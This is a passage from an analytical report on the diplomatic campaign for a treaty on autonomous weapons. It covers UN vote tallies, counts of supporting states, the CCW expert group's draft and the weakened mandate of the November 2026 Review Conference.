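Each resolution passed by a wide margin. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. The 2026 row gives only the committee vote because the full Assembly takes up the committee's drafts in December.

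| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voting no in the full Assembly (2026: in committee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

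The campaign overstated the significance of these numbers. It announced the first committee vote under the headline *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, but a yes vote did not commit a government to a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom voted yes in both 2023 and 2024 while opposing treaty negotiations in Geneva.

Human Rights Watch also pointed to the "record number" of votes in favour in December 2024. The full Assembly's total rose by 14 from 2023 because of better attendance. According to the roll calls, 17 states that had missed the 2023 vote voted yes in 2024. Among states that voted both times, support fell slightly. Mali, Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates moved to yes, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine moved from yes to abstaining.

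Five of those seven (the three Baltic states, Poland and Ukraine) are also among the six states that left the Mine Ban Treaty or announced its suspension in 2025. The roll call does not record their reasons, but their votes fit the same pattern of states near Russia becoming warier of limits on their weapons. The shift did not last for most of them. In 2025, only Poland abstained, and none of the five voted no.

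India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and did neither in 2025. China abstained in all three years, although it had once called for a ban on using autonomous weapons.

The most important change was in the United States, which voted yes under President Biden and no under President Trump. It had always resisted treaty negotiations, so the new reference to them in the 2025 text may have contributed. But that December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States also voted against a resolution that only set up informal exchanges on military AI, so its objections evidently went beyond one phrase about autonomous weapons. Israel, which had abstained twice, also voted no in 2025.

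This weakened the case for modest resolutions. Austria and its partners had kept the texts mild to avoid losing the support of military powers, but by the end of 2025 they had lost the United States anyway. They could also have lost many more votes and still passed a resolution, since the one that launched the nuclear weapons ban negotiations had about 50 fewer supporters than the autonomous weapons resolutions usually received. Nobody knows how many states would have voted for negotiations in New York, because they never voted on that question.

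### No host for treaty negotiations

No government is known to have offered to lead a separate treaty process, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Austria was the obvious candidate. It had helped to start the nuclear ban process, led the 2022 statement and the first resolution, and hosted the largest conference. It also led the 21 states, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, that tabled the 2025 draft resolution.

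Austria, the campaign's most active government ally, used its position to press the CCW to act. The texts it sponsored kept the expert group at the centre, and by 2025 they placed the "future negotiations" in the context of the group's work. Austria had not necessarily ruled out another forum for good, but it was not offering one while the expert group still had a mandate.

Canada and Norway were not among the 21 states that tabled the 2025 draft. Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations" at the First Committee in October 2026, as Løvold reports, but it meant the mandate that the CCW would adopt the next month. In September, ministers at a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments had called for treaty negotiations, and they too wanted the CCW Review Conference to start them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call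 for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### From 40 supporters to 130

Human Rights Watch counted 40 supporters of new law in December 2021. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* put the number in favour of a legally binding instrument at 130. The figures suggest that support more than tripled, but the two organisations counted differently.

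Human Rights Watch named each of its 40 countries and left out "dozens more" that had backed the goal only through a regional group or the Non-Aligned Movement. The campaign counts states that "have expressed their support", a phrase broad enough to include those countries. The two counts already differed widely in 2021, when the campaign's figure was 68. By November 2022, before any of the regional conferences had met, Human Rights Watch was also citing more than 70, so it had probably adopted a broader count.

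The campaign's own count of supporting states is a fairer measure. It rose from 68 in December 2021 to 100 in October 2023 and 130 in August 2026, nearly doubling. Even this count overstates how many governments were ready to act. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations on the text that the expert group had drafted, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a similar total, but Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring project, so this is not an independent check. The number of states in favour of negotiations had also grown quickly, from 42 a year earlier.

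The new strategy probably produced some of the growth. Only 18 of the 48 states in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa were on Human Rights Watch's 2021 list, so the regions' three joint texts could account for up to 30 of the 90 additional supporters. The timing also fits, since the total rose by roughly 30 in the eleven months to October 2023, a period that included the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago, and then took almost three years to rise by another 30.

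Other causes in the same period included the spread of AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Guterres's deadline. Some of the 30 may also have supported a treaty earlier through the Non-Aligned Movement, in which case the conferences only made their position more visible. The strongest evidence that the conferences had an effect comes from the Caribbean. None of the Caribbean Community's 14 sovereign members was on the 2021 list, but less than two years later they had a common declaration in favour of a treaty.

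## Did the campaign leave Geneva, and what happened there by November 2026?

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch both kept going to CCW meetings in Geneva, although in 2022 Stop Killer Robots had called the CCW "a failed forum" and Human Rights Watch had concluded that it had run its course. By 2026 they were again asking CCW members for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as they had before the conference of December 2021.

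### Why the campaigners asked again

The CCW was working hardly any better than in 2022. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure only if other states restricted the role of observers, so the delegates met informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The campaign followed that meeting and saw no notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). A year later, states struggled to find a country willing to chair the meeting and cut a three-day agenda to half an hour of administrative decisions.

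The campaign came closest to explaining its position in Elizabeth Minor's article for Stop Killer Robots, *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). By then 46 states, including some with a declared military interest in the weapons, had said that the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Minor argued that the CCW remained an important part of the law of war and that its members should resist deliberate attempts to erode it. But she also wrote that achieving a treaty was "ultimately more important than the forum" and urged states to consider all their options.

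Human Rights Watch gave a similar reason at an online consultation that the expert group's chair held for observers on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026). It said the draft showed governments converging on many important issues, and it asked them to adopt a mandate in November to negotiate a legally binding instrument. It repeated the request to the expert group on 1 September (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026) and pressed for decisive action again four days before the Review Conference (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

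In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots asked for a CCW protocol but called the forum "less important than starting the process itself". It said that if some states refused to take part, the others should go ahead without them.

None of these statements explains why the objections Human Rights Watch raised in 2022 no longer ruled out working through the CCW. By 2026 there was more of a shared aim and the expert group had a deadline, but the consensus rule was unchanged and Russia was still trying to restrict observers.

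The campaigners were most likely following Austria and the other governments they depended on, which were all still working through the CCW. They also risked little by asking for a mandate, since a refusal would strengthen the argument for leaving.

The campaigners had to accept a draft that left out much of what they wanted. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, one of the two main prohibitions they had sought since 2021. Human Rights Watch told the expert group in September that adding this ban could "wait for negotiations".

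### From "a set of elements" to the September report

The draft came out of a mandate that CCW members agreed in November 2023. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the wording that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out in New York (Government of the Netherlands). The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed the United States to help write the elements without accepting that they would become a treaty. The group had to report by the Seventh Review Conference, at the end of 2026.

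In den Bosch worked from a single document, the "rolling text", which he revised as delegations commented. The 2025 talks started from a version dated 26 November 2024, and he issued several more during the year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The rolling text gave delegations three years to debate the same paragraphs. This was a practical improvement on 2021 and 2022, when the chairs' conclusions were written near the end of each year's talks and dropped on the last day.

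The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached provisional consensus on a description of the weapons by the 18 December 2025 version of its *Rolling text* (2025). The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Human Rights Watch worried that the word "identify" could narrow the category. A state might argue, for example, that a weapon falls outside the description if a person identifies the possible targets and the machine only chooses among them.

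The rest of the text followed the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations. In January, Human Rights Watch objected that the prohibitions mostly repeated existing humanitarian law. It wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, but the text only required states to preserve "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

The regulations were more substantial. The draft before the group on 1 September said what human control involves, and Human Rights Watch singled out four parts of it:

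- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, the types of target and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

The group adopted its final report by consensus, at a session that began on 31 August and ran into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch wrote that "certain states, including Russia and the United States," had weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version lost the following:

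- **References to design and development.** Engineers settle much of how controllable a weapon is at these stages, long before a commander uses it.
- **International law other than humanitarian law.** Human rights law is the main limit on police use of force, so the narrower scope leaves policing out.
- **The reference to ethical considerations.** The campaign's case against weapons that target people depends heavily on ethics, because existing law does not clearly forbid them.
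- **Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.** A commander cannot really control a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee. An earlier draft had included this language, In den Bosch's team had dropped it by January, and it was back in the draft by September.

The Washington Post quoted a person familiar with the talks calling the process "death by a thousand paper cuts", as Løvold noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his accounts need the same caution as the campaign's.

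The report still described the weapons, affirmed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricted systems that cannot comply with it. The expert group had never agreed on so much before. Human Rights Watch considered the text good enough to start negotiations. But a treaty that went no further would have been closer to a codification of existing law than to the treaty the campaign had proposed in 2021.

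### Use on the battlefield

The campaigners' case for acting quickly depended on how far the weapons had already spread. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, its advocacy paper for the Review Conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross called them "already a reality". Activists told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in select instances in some conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. In August 2026 the New York Times reported civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

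Much of the other evidence in the debate concerns software that recommends targets to a person, which is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI this way to help choose targets very quickly. Most reports of drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan do not specify whether a pilot or the drone picked the target. The evidence therefore points to limited use of autonomous weapons, mainly in Ukraine, though outsiders often cannot tell how much of the targeting was automated.

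### Proposals for a protocol

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Under the proposal, an expert group would meet for twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and produce a draft that year. The proposal contained no specific prohibitions; negotiators would have built on the September report.

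On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee responsible for the mandate, circulated a version with a slower timetable. It set aside fifteen days for negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Stop Killer Robots kept insisting on a one-year timetable. Løvold reported that it also said states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

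Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument at the conference's midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the number at around 100, so the campaign's figure looks sound. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline.

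### The Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak as an observer. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen interviewed, said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. Non-member states also lost access to the negotiations. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest on the last day.

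The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this and told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months. Diplomats who spoke to the newspaper accused Russia, the other main opponent, of filibustering in bad faith, but they thought the US delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

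Other governments' positions are less clear. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the states that favoured a non-binding agreement, but also reported that European and NATO states had expressed support for a protocol or willingness to accept one. Europe was evidently divided, and some governments may have been willing to accept a protocol even if they preferred something else.

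The Guardian also named China among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. This would be a notable shift, since China had abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions. But China may have meant only a protocol on the narrow class of uncontrollable weapons it had long been willing to ban.

The wording of the mandate weakened in stages, which Løvold (2026) traced in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

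| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
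| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The concessions on Friday night brought the text close to France's hybrid. Even the 2:00 version no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

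The conference accepted the last version before dawn. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the mandate, the group will work within humanitarian law on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

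### What "elaborate an instrument" is worth

Campaigners treated the result as a failure. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The mandate guarantees neither negotiations nor a protocol, so by the standard the group set in October, states should have refused it. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

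Officials were more positive. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Switzerland had reason to present the conference well because it had presided over it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat who attended the talks told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

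The earlier mandates partly support the optimists' view. The group was asked to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023. It is now asked to elaborate the instrument itself, even though the United States had objected to the word "instrument" in 2021.

The mandate's verb, "elaborate", is stronger than it sounds. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Unlike that committee, the CCW's group does not know whether it is writing a convention-style protocol or a set of guidelines, and any state can veto the decision in 2028. The mandate is a small procedural advance that did nothing to resolve the disagreement over binding law.

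### Article 8 and the routes outside the CCW

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, the Secretary-General must convene a conference to negotiate it. All states may attend, so Egypt and other non-members could take part. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August in case the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate.

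The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 make a majority. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, which is a majority on paper. The number reached 70 in September.

Those 70 states had not agreed to an Article 8 conference, though. They had said they were ready to negotiate when everyone expected the Review Conference to decide the matter by consensus. Calling a conference against the wishes of Russia and the United States would be a bolder step, and a government that has just accepted a two-year mandate may want to wait for its results. If only six of the 70 held back, the proposal would fall short. Other votes may be available among the 98 supporters of a binding instrument, but some of them may not want to pursue a treaty through this conference.

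Article 8 also does not settle whether the conference could adopt a protocol by vote. It allows states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the conference that wrote the convention adopted it by consensus in 1980. Opponents would cite that precedent. Supporters could answer that the convention does not mention consensus and, as Rosert and Sauer pointed out, does not rule out majority voting. The two sides would probably argue about this when setting the rules of procedure, before they discussed any weapon, and Russia has already held up a meeting at length over such rules.

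The alternative is a process outside the CCW. The expert group's chair, In den Bosch, had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference failed to agree, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Løvold concluded in November that states serious about binding rules would now have to go elsewhere. Rauf also thought the most committed states were increasingly prepared to do so. But he expected the decision on an "Oslo Process", like the one that produced the cluster munitions ban, to depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority then has the political will to act.
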